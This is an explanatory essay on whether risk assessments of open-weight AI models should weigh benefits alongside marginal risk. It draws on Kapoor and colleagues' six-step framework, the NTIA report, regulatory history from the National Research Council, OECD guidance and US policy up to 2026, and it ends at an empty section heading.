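# Should a risk assessment for open AI models include benefits?

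## What a risk analysis measures and what a cost-benefit analysis adds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through a hosted service, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model). In much of the literature, an open-weight model is called an "open foundation model". People commonly call these models "open source", although, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data.

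Developers and governments assess what harm could follow if a model's weights become public. Some of these assessments count only risks, while others also count what people would gain. The same estimate of harm can lead to different decisions about whether, when and in what form to release a model, depending on what else the decision-maker counts.

### Five properties behind both the risks and the benefits

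Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw copies, and no way to monitor how people use them.

Broader access spares users the cost of training a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Universities and criminal groups can both avoid that cost by downloading the weights. However, not everyone who can download a model can run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they also note that one capable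 team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users only have to download the result.

Customisation also brings both benefits and risks. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, lets a small team adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it also lets someone train away the model's refusals. Closed models differ here only in degree, since some developers sell fine-tuning through an API and users find prompts that get around safeguards.

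A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines and never send confidential records to the developer. But the developer then cannot see how the model is used, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or close an abuser's account. This makes the harms and benefits of release hard to count.

A developer also cannot recall the weights after release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual malicious users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can pass them on. A 2024 report on models with widely available weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Permanence also lets researchers rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later,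 whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

An assessor who counts only harms therefore leaves out the benefits of each property, which may be intentional.

### Risk, expected harm and marginal risk

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues both define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but neither specifies how to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply likelihood by severity. This gives the expected harm, the average yearly loss if the same situation recurred many times. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists expected harm as one of five common technical meanings of "risk". Others include the unwanted event itself and its probability alone, so two people arguing about "the risk" of a release may mean different things.

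Multiplying probability by harm also loses information. A 0.4 per cent chance of losing 500 million dollars and a 40 per cent chance of losing 5 million dollars both have an expected harm of 2 million dollars, but many people would not treat them alike.

A risk analysis is an estimate of how likely and how severe harms are, with no judgement on whether they are worth accepting. A risk assessment is the process or document that reports the analysis, and some assessments also compare the result with a limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what the analysis can look like for deliberate misuse. They divide the danger into pathways, such as different kinds of cyberattack, and for each one they calculate:

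expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI can raise any of the three factors. Anterola and colleagues compute each pathway's expected harm with AI, subtract its expected harm without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how people access the model. This multiplier is 1 for a public API and lower for more restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safety layers. Other analyses can reuse this structure, especially the subtraction, but not the numbers in the cyber version, which Anterola and colleagues say are their own illustrative guesses.

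Without the subtraction, an analysis would charge a model with harm that was going to happen anyway. The quantity of interest for a release is its marginal risk, the harm that open release adds compared with a stated alternative:

marginal risk = expected harm with open release − expected harm under the alternative

"Marginal" here means additional, not small. The comparison is with whatever would happen without open release, such as hosted access or no release at all. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing misuse around this comparison.

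### What benefits add to the calculation

A cost-benefit analysis compares everything an option is expected to gain and lose, so that a decision-maker can rank the options. For open release it needs one more quantity, the marginal benefit, which is the gain that release adds compared with the same alternative. Then:

net benefit = marginal benefit − marginal risk

An example with invented figures shows how the two analyses differ. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would do 500 million dollars of harm. The chance of such an attack is 2.0 per cent a year if the developer keeps its model private and 2.4 per cent if it publishes the weights. Publishing raises expected harm from 10 million dollars a year to 12 million, so the marginal risk is 2 million dollars a year.

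Now suppose release also brings 5 million dollars a year in benefits, say from cheaper software and faster research. The net benefit is 3 million, and a cost-benefit analysis favours release. If the benefits are only 1 million, release loses 1 million a year and the analysis counts against it. The risk analysis is identical in both cases, so someone who read only that could not tell whether release had a net benefit.

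In the favourable case, the 5 million is also the opportunity cost of withholding the model, meaning the benefit that people give up if the developer does not release it openly. A risk analysis leaves this cost out, so withholding the model appears to avoid 2 million dollars of expected harm at no cost.

A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which a developer does not release a model or releases it only under added conditions. Under a limit of 1 million dollars in added expected harm, the developer would reject the release in both cases, even if the benefits were 50 million dollars.

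The formula for net benefit doesn't show who gains and who loses. In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) objects to cost-benefit analysis because many such analyses calculate the balance for society as a whole but not for each person. In the invented example, the 5 million might go to software firms while the expected harm falls on hospital patients, and the net benefit would still be 3 million.

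### Both sides need the same alternative

The result depends most on which alternative the open release is compared with, and it is easy to change that alternative halfway through without noticing. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the developer has a third option, which is to offer the model through a hosted service with monitoring. This puts the yearly chance of the attack at 2.3 per cent and delivers most of the benefits.

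| Option | Expected harm per year | Benefit per year | Net benefit against no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $10.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| Hosted access | $11.5 million | $4.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Open release | $12.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

Compared with no release, open release has a net benefit of 3 million dollars a year. Compared with hosted access, it adds 0.5 million in expected harm and only 0.3 million in benefits, so it is slightly worse. Both comparisons are correct, but combining figures from the two gives misleading results. Subtracting the risk relative to hosted access (0.5 million) from the benefits relative to no release (5 million) gives a net benefit of 4.5 million, which doesn't describe any choice that anyone faces. Subtracting the risk relative to no release (2 million) from the benefits relative to hosted access (0.3 million) gives a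 loss of 1.7 million. Advocates on either side can therefore get the answer they want without misreporting any of the numbers.

Whether open release meets the limit of 1 million also depends on the alternative. It does not meet the limit when compared with no release, but it does when compared with hosted access.

NTIA's report applies the same test to risks and benefits. It defines marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available model weights add compared with closed models or other technologies, and it sets three conditions for counting them. The effect must differ in size between open and closed versions of such models. It must be greater than the effect of less capable AI models and of non-AI tools, such as search engines. It must also come from future releases and go beyond the effect of open weights already in circulation. NTIA concedes that effects meeting all three conditions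 are hard to assess on current evidence, because most research examines models that have already been released.

How much capability a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, measures the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. Across one group of tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight one. Converting these differences in capability into expected harm would require estimates of who would use the model and how often they would succeed.

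If a developer withholds a model, people may still get a comparable capability from a substitute, meaning another model or tool. Good substitutes let both attackers and beneficial users manage without the withheld model, so they reduce both marginal risk and marginal benefit, though not necessarily equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines an adequate substitute separately for each actor, capability and time horizon. A model that can replace the withheld one for finding software flaws may not be able to replace it for carrying out an intrusion or repairing the flaws.

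Measuring only the risk that each release adds can miss a large total increase. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up. In the invented example, five releases that each add 0.4 percentage points would double the yearly chance of the attack from 2 to 4 per cent, although each one adds only 2 million dollars in expected harm over the one before.

### How large, whether acceptable, which is best

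Much of the disagreement about benefits comes from treating three questions as one: how large the risk is, whether it is acceptable, and which option is best. In the invented example, the risk is 2 million dollars a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on a standard that someone has to supply separately. Which option is best depends on the benefits and on which options are compared. Adding hosted access to the list changed which option was best, even though every figure for open release stayed the same.

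Several of the works above deliberately go no further than the size of the risk. Anterola and colleagues state that their cyber calculation does not determine release decisions, and the gpt-oss study leaves the final judgement on the level of risk to a separate process at OpenAI. Commey's model, by contrast, ranks four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It takes each policy's benefits over time and subtracts expected harm and a one-time loss for irreversible effects. Each policy ranks first under some set of assumptions, so the ranking depends on the values fed in.

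Regulators have long wanted to keep these questions apart. According to the US National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the council's 1983 report recommended a conceptual distinction between risk assessment, the scientific work, and risk management, the policy choice that follows. A 1980 report on acceptable risk for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more doubtful. It said that separating facts from values greatly clarifies a debate, but that a clean separation is often impossible. It also said that the controlling factor in many decisions is how the problem is defined, including which options and consequences are considered. The choice of alternative is part of that definition, so it can decide the outcome even though it looks like a technical setting in the risk analysis.

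There are three positions on what a risk assessment for an open-weight model should contain. The first is that it should report how much harm release would add and leave benefits to whoever makes the release decision. The second is that a figure for harm cannot guide that decision by itself, so the assessment should report marginal benefit alongside marginal risk. The third is that someone should first set the highest risk that any release may carry, and benefits should count only in choosing among options below that limit.

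## The case for assessing risks alone

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for estimating how much misuse open-weight models add, and left benefits out of it. They adapted the method from threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and which defences already exist.

Kapoor and colleagues describe an October 2023 study from MIT as a cautionary tale. In it, Gopal and colleagues examined what a malicious user could learn from open language models about creating a pandemic pathogen. They concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared to be necessary, but they did not check how much of the same information was already on the internet. RAND, a US research organisation, and OpenAI later made that comparison with the models of the time. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly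 better than people who had only the internet.

### The six steps

1. Threat identification. The assessor names a specific misuse, such as spear-phishing (fraudulent emails written for a particular victim), and sets out who would do it, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
2. Existing risk. How much of this misuse would happen if there were no open models?
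3. Existing defences. What already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well does it work?
4. Evidence of marginal risk. What do open models add, given the existing risk and the existing defences?
5. Ease of defence. How hard would it be to build new defences against the added risk, or to strengthen old ones?
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. What does the estimate take for granted, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt?

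The fourth step determines the marginal risk from the results of the previous two. If a model only repeats biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia, the risk already existed. If an email filter catches phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, machine-written ones add little risk. Open models add risk when they make something newly possible, or when they produce more harmful material than existing defences can handle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child abuse images overwhelming the police.

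The assessor can also compare open release with hosted access. The third step then has to cover the hosted service's safeguards, including how often users get around them. Otherwise the analysis assumes that closed models are safe.

The idea of marginal risk has spread well beyond this framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge openness by its marginal risk, which the report defines to cover decreases in risk as well as increases. The framework's fifth step also allows for decreases, since Kapoor and colleagues note that open models may help people build defences, such as better detectors of disinformation. So an otherwise risk-only analysis includes at least one kind of benefit, better defence.

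### Two cases from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and described both analyses as preliminary. One was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software. The other was digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent.

| Step | Automated vulnerability detection | Non-consensual intimate imagery |
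|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already serve this purpose; one bot on the Telegram messaging service made over 100,000 images |
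| Existing defences | Layers of security, payments to people who report flaws, and defenders' own use of the same tools | Coordinated removal of known images from online platforms; little control over the software |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Real incidents; users fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the result |
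| Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems | Models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but acting against specially tailored models and the images is |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards later models have |
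| Judgement | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The existing risk is serious in both cases, so the different judgements come from the fourth and fifth steps. A developer of closed image models can block requests for sexual images of real people, but users of an open model can easily remove such a block. Hosted access makes less difference to vulnerability detection, because asking a model to find flaws in code is a normal part of security work, and even a developer who sees every request would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both spotted the flaw. One example can't establish that the two were equally capable, but it shows how a hosted alternative might fail to reduce the risk.

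Both judgements date from early 2024, and the one on cybersecurity is now out of date because AI systems have become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption that made it vulnerable: that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. They also warn in their summary that a low marginal risk today does not rule out a higher one later. Because the analysis states its assumptions, readers can now check them one by one, which would be much harder if it had reported only a conclusion.

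Neither judgement is about a particular release. The baseline in the second step is a world with no open models, but a developer deciding whether to publish one more has to compare it with those already available. A new image model may add little harm even though open image models as a group have added a great deal. The framework can handle this because Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines.

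### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven published studies, each on a different type of misuse. They found six of the studies incomplete. Four of the seven had no evidence of marginal risk, and two had only some.

Gopal and colleagues, for instance, fully covered only the first step in their study of pathogens. In a 2023 study of disinformation, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine whether the extra propaganda would persuade anyone or how much it would cost to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs much more than writing, so cheaper writing might barely change the total cost of a campaign.

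The complete study was by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1 per cent of such material on the forums they examined. They showed that most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a series of open image models, and explained why watermarks and monitoring worked poorly when anyone could alter the model. They also covered the law, the removal of abusive images from training data, and the extra work for moderators and police.

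Six out of seven can't be used to estimate how much of the whole literature is incomplete, because Kapoor and colleagues picked one study per type of misuse and did not require studies to compare open models with closed ones. They also applied their own new standard to other people's work, and some of them worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But they give reasons for every score, so a reader can dispute each one. They stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, though it can't show, without further evidence, that open models increase the risk to society.

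### What the authors say about benefits

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, and it does not consider "the opportunity cost of *not* releasing a model openly". They add that it covers only known risks and can't make developers, social media companies and hosting sites work together, even where an analysis shows that they should. Adding benefits would not fix either of these last two limits.

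They do not deny that benefits matter. In a separate part of the same paper, they discuss benefits such as faster innovation and scientific research. They call the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and recommend that competition regulators measure them.

They also never argue at length that a risk assessment should leave out benefits, but they do argue that the framework helps people find out where they disagree. This section reconstructs the rest of the case for a narrow scope, partly from older work on regulating chemicals.

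### Finding the disagreement

Two researchers may disagree about whether open language models increase the risk of biological attacks without disagreeing on any fact. One may have asked whether a model gives accurate information about pathogens, and the other whether the internet already provides it, which are different steps of the analysis. Similar disagreements arise when people discuss "cybersecurity risk" as a single thing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that writing malware and finding vulnerabilities are separate threats that each need their own analysis.

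A single figure for net benefit can hide disagreement about risk. Suppose one analyst estimates the marginal risk of a release at 2 million dollars a year and the marginal benefit at 3 million, while another estimates 9 million and 10 million. Both report a net benefit of 1 million, but the second analyst thinks the release is more than four times as dangerous. Someone deciding how much to spend on defences would want to know about this difference.

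This is a reason to report the risk separately, but it doesn't justify leaving benefits out, since an assessment could show both figures and how the analyst reached each one.

### Keeping estimates apart from value judgements

Long before the debate about AI, people argued that whoever estimates a risk should not also decide whether it is worth taking. A standard source for this idea is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after bitter disputes about how agencies regulated substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde.

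The Red Book gives credibility as a reason for keeping risk assessment distinct from risk management. If people see that the economic or political effects of a decision have influenced the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy. The Red Book adds that the perception of such influence alone can be enough.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to publish a model. If one team praises the benefits of release and reports a low risk in the same document, readers may suspect that enthusiasm for the benefits affected the estimate, and that suspicion is harmful even when the estimate is sound.

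An assessment that leaves out benefits still involves value judgments, and the committee never claimed otherwise. Where data run out, assessors must choose among scientifically plausible assumptions, and the committee accepted that these choices can involve policy as well as science. It wanted agencies to settle them in advance through uniform guidelines. D. Warner North, who served on the committee, explained why in a later publication by the National Academies, the organisation to which the council belongs. Without a consistent policy, the choices would be left to individual assessors, or open to influence from managers who already wanted to regulate or not to regulate.

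A company that hopes to publish an open-weight model can compare open release with whichever alternative makes the marginal risk look smallest, even if its assessment never mentions benefits. A rule that sets the alternatives in advance would do more to prevent this than a rule against discussing benefits.

The Red Book committee did not want a separate organisation to assess risks. It found no clear evidence that agencies with separate staffs had less trouble with outside influence, and it thought assessors had to talk to officials to know which policy options to make calculations for. It relied on written assessments and review by independent scientists, and would have excluded any reviewer whose employer had a substantial interest in the substance. AI developers often assess their own models and also decide whether to release them. OpenAI, for example, had a separate process for judging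 the risk of gpt-oss, but that process was still within the company. By the Red Book's standard, such an assessment needs outside review whether or not it includes benefits.

### One analysis for several decisions

A risk-only analysis can also be useful to people with different goals. A government considering restrictions, a website deciding whether to host a model and a hospital preparing for cyberattacks could all use the same estimate of added harm, but they would not agree on which benefits to count. A developer, for instance, may count the customers it gains, which a government has little reason to treat as a public benefit. If the assessor leaves benefits out, each reader can add the ones they consider relevant.

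Users of a risk assessment face different alternatives, so a single figure for marginal risk can't serve them all. If a website refuses to host a model, another site may host it instead, so the refusal might prevent very little harm. The developer can prevent much more by keeping the weights private. The assessor would need to estimate the harm under several alternatives and let each user pick the relevant comparison.

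### Vague benefits and unmeasured harms

The claim that releasing a model will "support innovation" is easy to make but hard to quantify. If nobody has estimated the harm either, a comparison of benefit and harm will probably reflect what the writer already believed. Requiring an analysis of the harm first makes it harder to dismiss a danger without examining it.

Recent evidence suggests that assessments of open models often leave out risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed four evaluation approaches for open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

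Developers may still have tested the other 36 families for safety. A developer could test a model extensively in the form it released and still fail a criterion designed for open weights. The result also can't show whether conditions have improved since Kapoor and colleagues checked their seven studies, because those were research papers about types of misuse, while Paskov and colleagues looked at evaluations of particular models. But for most of the 37 families, adding benefits to the assessment would have meant comparing them with a risk that nobody had evaluated in the way Paskov and colleagues consider necessary.

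Assessing the risks of open models takes a lot of work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how hard it is to evaluate thousands of models with different designs while new ones keep appearing. Tampering tests, in which the evaluator modifies the model as an attacker might, are especially demanding because fine-tuning requires a lot of computing. Yet users can modify any open-weight model, so an evaluation that skips these tests may measure safeguards that an attacker would remove.

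The evidence from the 37 families supports doing the risk analysis properly, and perhaps first, more than it supports leaving benefits out. Vague claims can mislead in either direction, and a document that lists only vague harms could lead someone to withhold a useful model for no good reason. The obvious remedy is to hold claims about benefits to the same standard as claims about harms. Kapoor and colleagues' steps would mostly carry over. The assessment would identify who would benefit, what they could already do without the model, and what open weights would add.

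### Does the assessment fit the decision?

In 1996, thirteen years after the Red Book, the National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* criticised the way agencies were using it. The report is about risk characterisation, the stage at which assessors describe a risk for the people who have to act on it. The Red Book had treated this as a summary at the end of the scientific work, a view the committee called "seriously deficient". The committee argued that assessors should find out at the start what the decision requires and let that largely determine what they analyse.

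One of its examples was dioxin, a toxic chemical. The US Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing its health risks, and much of the dispute was about how strongly dioxin causes cancer. Officials were likely to use the results in decisions such as where to build waste incinerators. But an incinerator releases many chemicals, cancer is only one possible harm, and the neighbours might care more about whether their area already had too many toxic sites. Even a perfect answer about dioxin and cancer would have settled only part of the question of where to build an incinerator.

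The committee's other example is closer to the debate about open models. The US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from proposed underground stores for nuclear waste, most recently at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But nobody had produced a comprehensive appraisal of the costs and risks of leaving the waste in temporary storage for several more decades.

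Kapoor and colleagues' framework partly avoids this mistake, because marginal risk compares the harm with what would happen otherwise. But it compares only harms. According to the National Academies, decision-makers and affected groups often also need to know the significant economic costs and benefits of the alternatives. The National Academies also warn that assessors can't decide what is relevant by starting from a formal definition of risk. If an outcome matters to the decision, the assessor should at least mention it, even if it can't be analysed systematically. Otherwise, they say, readers may think someone has examined it and found no risk. A document that never mentions benefits could similarly mislead people about the opportunity cost.

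In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Academies kept the Red Book's overall approach but recommended that agencies treat risk assessment as a way to compare options "rather than as an end in itself". They also recommended that assessors, officials and affected groups meet early and, where appropriate, agree on a clear set of options to examine.

The report also shows how the form of a result can limit its use. For many chemicals, regulators set a "reference dose", an amount that is probably harmless. This doesn't show how much the risk rises at higher doses, so officials can't easily compare the risk with the benefits of a policy. Kapoor and colleagues' judgements have a similar problem, because nobody can subtract a "considerable" marginal risk from 5 million dollars of benefits.

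These criticisms are hard to answer if the assessor alone chooses what to measure, reports one verdict against one baseline, and expects people to decide from it. But they do not rule out a risk-only assessment as one part of a larger process. The 1996 committee also insisted on protecting analysis from political pressure, and said that analysis cannot determine whether losing a wetland matters more than losing ten jobs. It accepted that a study of only costs or only risks can be appropriate by itself. In its view, bias arises when the research as a whole leans too far towards one framing of the problem.

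To fit into such a process, a risk-only assessment has to estimate the harm under every option the decision-maker is considering. In the earlier invented example, it would have to report the expected harm of each option, including hosted access, and not just the difference between open release and no release. Someone else can then add estimates of the benefits and compare the options.

Some decisions can be made without assessing benefits. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was feasible to act against image models that people had tailored for abuse, and against the spread of the abusive images. Neither step requires working out the total value of open-weight models.

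Deciding whether to publish a model requires an estimate of the benefits, unless a fixed limit on risk has already settled the matter. Without such a limit, an assessment of risks alone is adequate only if someone else estimates the benefits of the same options in time for the decision. If nobody does, the decision-maker must either treat the benefits as zero or guess.

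## The case for counting benefits alongside risks

People who want benefits counted usually point to what is lost when a developer keeps a model's weights private. A start-up may pay more for AI, a hospital may go without a tool it could have run on its own machines, and a researcher may have to drop an experiment. Nobody reports these losses as incidents, so they are easy to overlook.

The argument has influential supporters. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that open models have "unique value for innovation" because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. It adds that many businesses and government bodies hold data they cannot send to such a provider, and that academic research often relies on access to weights. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower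 AI costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

An assessment that covers only risks can still weaken the case for restricting open models, although supporters of including benefits sometimes say it can count only against release. For example, Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, which gave anyone who wanted to restrict them because of that threat less reason to do so. A risk-only assessment can even find that release reduces harm.

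If benefits count as zero, even a release that adds only $50,000 a year in expected harm is a net loss. Most people would still approve it, either because they assume the benefits are worth more than that or because they think so small a risk is acceptable. Neither judgment comes from the risk analysis. Unless the release reduces harm, a risk-only analysis can remove an objection to it but can't provide a reason for it. Such an analysis is enough where developers may publish unless someone shows a serious danger, but not where they have to justify publishing.

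### Five benefits and their limits

Kapoor and colleagues list five benefits of open-weight models. The first, and the only one they present without caveats, is that more people get to decide how a model should behave. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to that of social media platforms and think the decision should reflect the views of the people it affects. With open weights, other developers can set different rules for their own users, but users can also remove a model's refusals.

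Open weights can also increase innovation, because companies can adapt a model to their private data or to a particular language. However, developers of open models generally don't get the user feedback and usage logs that help closed developers improve their products. Customisation also spreads users across many versions, which weakens economies of scale, although new techniques for merging models might recover some of the loss. Kapoor and colleagues add that a model's capabilities and the quality of its API affect its usefulness. Some of the innovation that people credit to openness may therefore come from the model's quality.

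The scientific benefit of an open model depends on the experiment. In 2022, Park and colleagues simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output they were studying. Researchers also need weights for several kinds of work on AI security and on how models function internally. To study how a model picks up biases and perhaps amplifies them, they also need its training data to compare with its behaviour. Without that data, it is also hard to tell whether a model did well on a test because it was trained on the questions. Few developers of open models publish their training data, so an assessment that credits a release with "accelerating science" should specify which research it makes possible.

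The fourth benefit is transparency. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model and may notice problems that its developer missed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that access doesn't guarantee anyone will look. Weights also don't show where the training data came from, how the developer treated its workers, or what happens to people affected by the model's use. Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that major open developers tended to be more transparent than closed ones. Publishing weights may not be the cause, since a company that favours openness may disclose more anyway.

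Finally, open models may increase competition and reduce dependence on a few systems. When many products use the same model, one flaw can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created huge security risks because so many computers had Intel or ARM-based processors. Customised open models may vary more in their behaviour. Firms can also build products on open models without paying to train their own. But open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the suppliers of computing power and specialised chips. They may also do little for choice or prices if customers choose models mainly for their quality.

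### How NTIA weighed risks and benefits

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, a government agency, tried to consider both benefits and risks, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for. It received 332 public comments, and it applied the same definition of "marginal" to benefits and risks. On public safety, for example, it considered whether open models would help non-experts make weapons or attack computer systems, and whether they would help with cyber defence, safety research and independent audits.

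NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, partly because a ban would have made it harder for researchers and regulators to learn about the technology, including its risks.

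Under the monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the evaluation. It would test leading closed models as well as open ones, because open models tend to reach similar capabilities months or years later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", since restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model. For each risk, the government would track one or more warning signs, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses.

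To illustrate how the plan might work, NTIA used the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. Its two indicators were how much training the person would need and how easily they could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the same person had to use a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. NTIA was not proposing these as actual thresholds.

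The example includes no benefits. NTIA wanted officials to consider them when setting the thresholds, and it suggested tracking indicators of benefit for decisions that required weighing benefits against risks. The government would consider intervening when "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The word "substantially" favours openness. If a release added 2 million dollars of expected harm and 1.8 million of benefits, a cost-benefit analysis would weigh slightly against it, but a government following NTIA's rule would probably not intervene. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *NTIA report reveals support for open AI models*, called this "a relatively high standard".

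The rule may also be hard to apply. NTIA said that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits of future models would be extremely difficult, even if people could predict exactly how well the models would perform. Officials who can't estimate either one will struggle to show that the risks are substantially greater than the benefits, so the rule would tend to leave models unrestricted.

### What happened to the monitoring plan

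President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and US policy moved towards promoting openness. The 2025 action plan gave NTIA the new role of bringing interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

The government has continued to test open models, although it is unclear how much NTIA's recommendation contributed to this. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI found that it was about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NTIA wanted the government to track a similar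 kind of delay.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI also found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had less than 5 per cent as many downloads in its first month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as gpt-oss had in the same period. Download counts are relevant to both benefits and risks, because a model that few people use will probably do less good and less harm.

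American open models seem to be getting less scrutiny. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned voluntary review of advanced AI models would not cover open ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to models from US companies, and added that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. NTIA, by contrast, had wanted some models tested before their developers published the weights, with public results where possible. The White House may have exempted open models because it thinks their benefits outweigh their risks, but outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the reasoning.

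### Benefits in a holistic assessment

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its mostly wealthy member countries, also recommends considering both marginal benefits and marginal risks, which its primer for policymakers, *AI Openness* (2025), discusses as parts of a "holistic" risk assessment. If an open model makes people more productive at creating content than traditional methods do, the OECD counts this benefit as an argument for release. If the model carries much greater risks of malicious use than existing technology, the OECD says decision-makers should ask whether better safeguards or greater benefits justify releasing it.

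In the productivity example, if a closed model offers the same improvement through a hosted service, most of the gain over traditional methods doesn't depend on open weights.

The OECD partly deals with this by asking decision-makers to consider other ways of getting the same benefits, and ways of reducing the risks without withholding the weights. It also notes that people may be unable to benefit if they lack computing power, data or skilled staff. For example, a university gains little from downloading a large model that it can't afford to run.

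The OECD warns against relying only on marginal comparisons, because tolerance for risk can gradually rise from one release to the next, which it calls the "boiling frog" effect. Such comparisons can also understate benefits, since a series of releases could transform a field even if each one adds only a little to the last. A summary of the primer *AI openness* on the OECD's AI policy website adds that marginal risks and benefits can differ between countries and sectors. The holistic approach therefore requires several comparisons, but the OECD doesn't explain how to combine them into a decision.

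### Getting the benefits without open release

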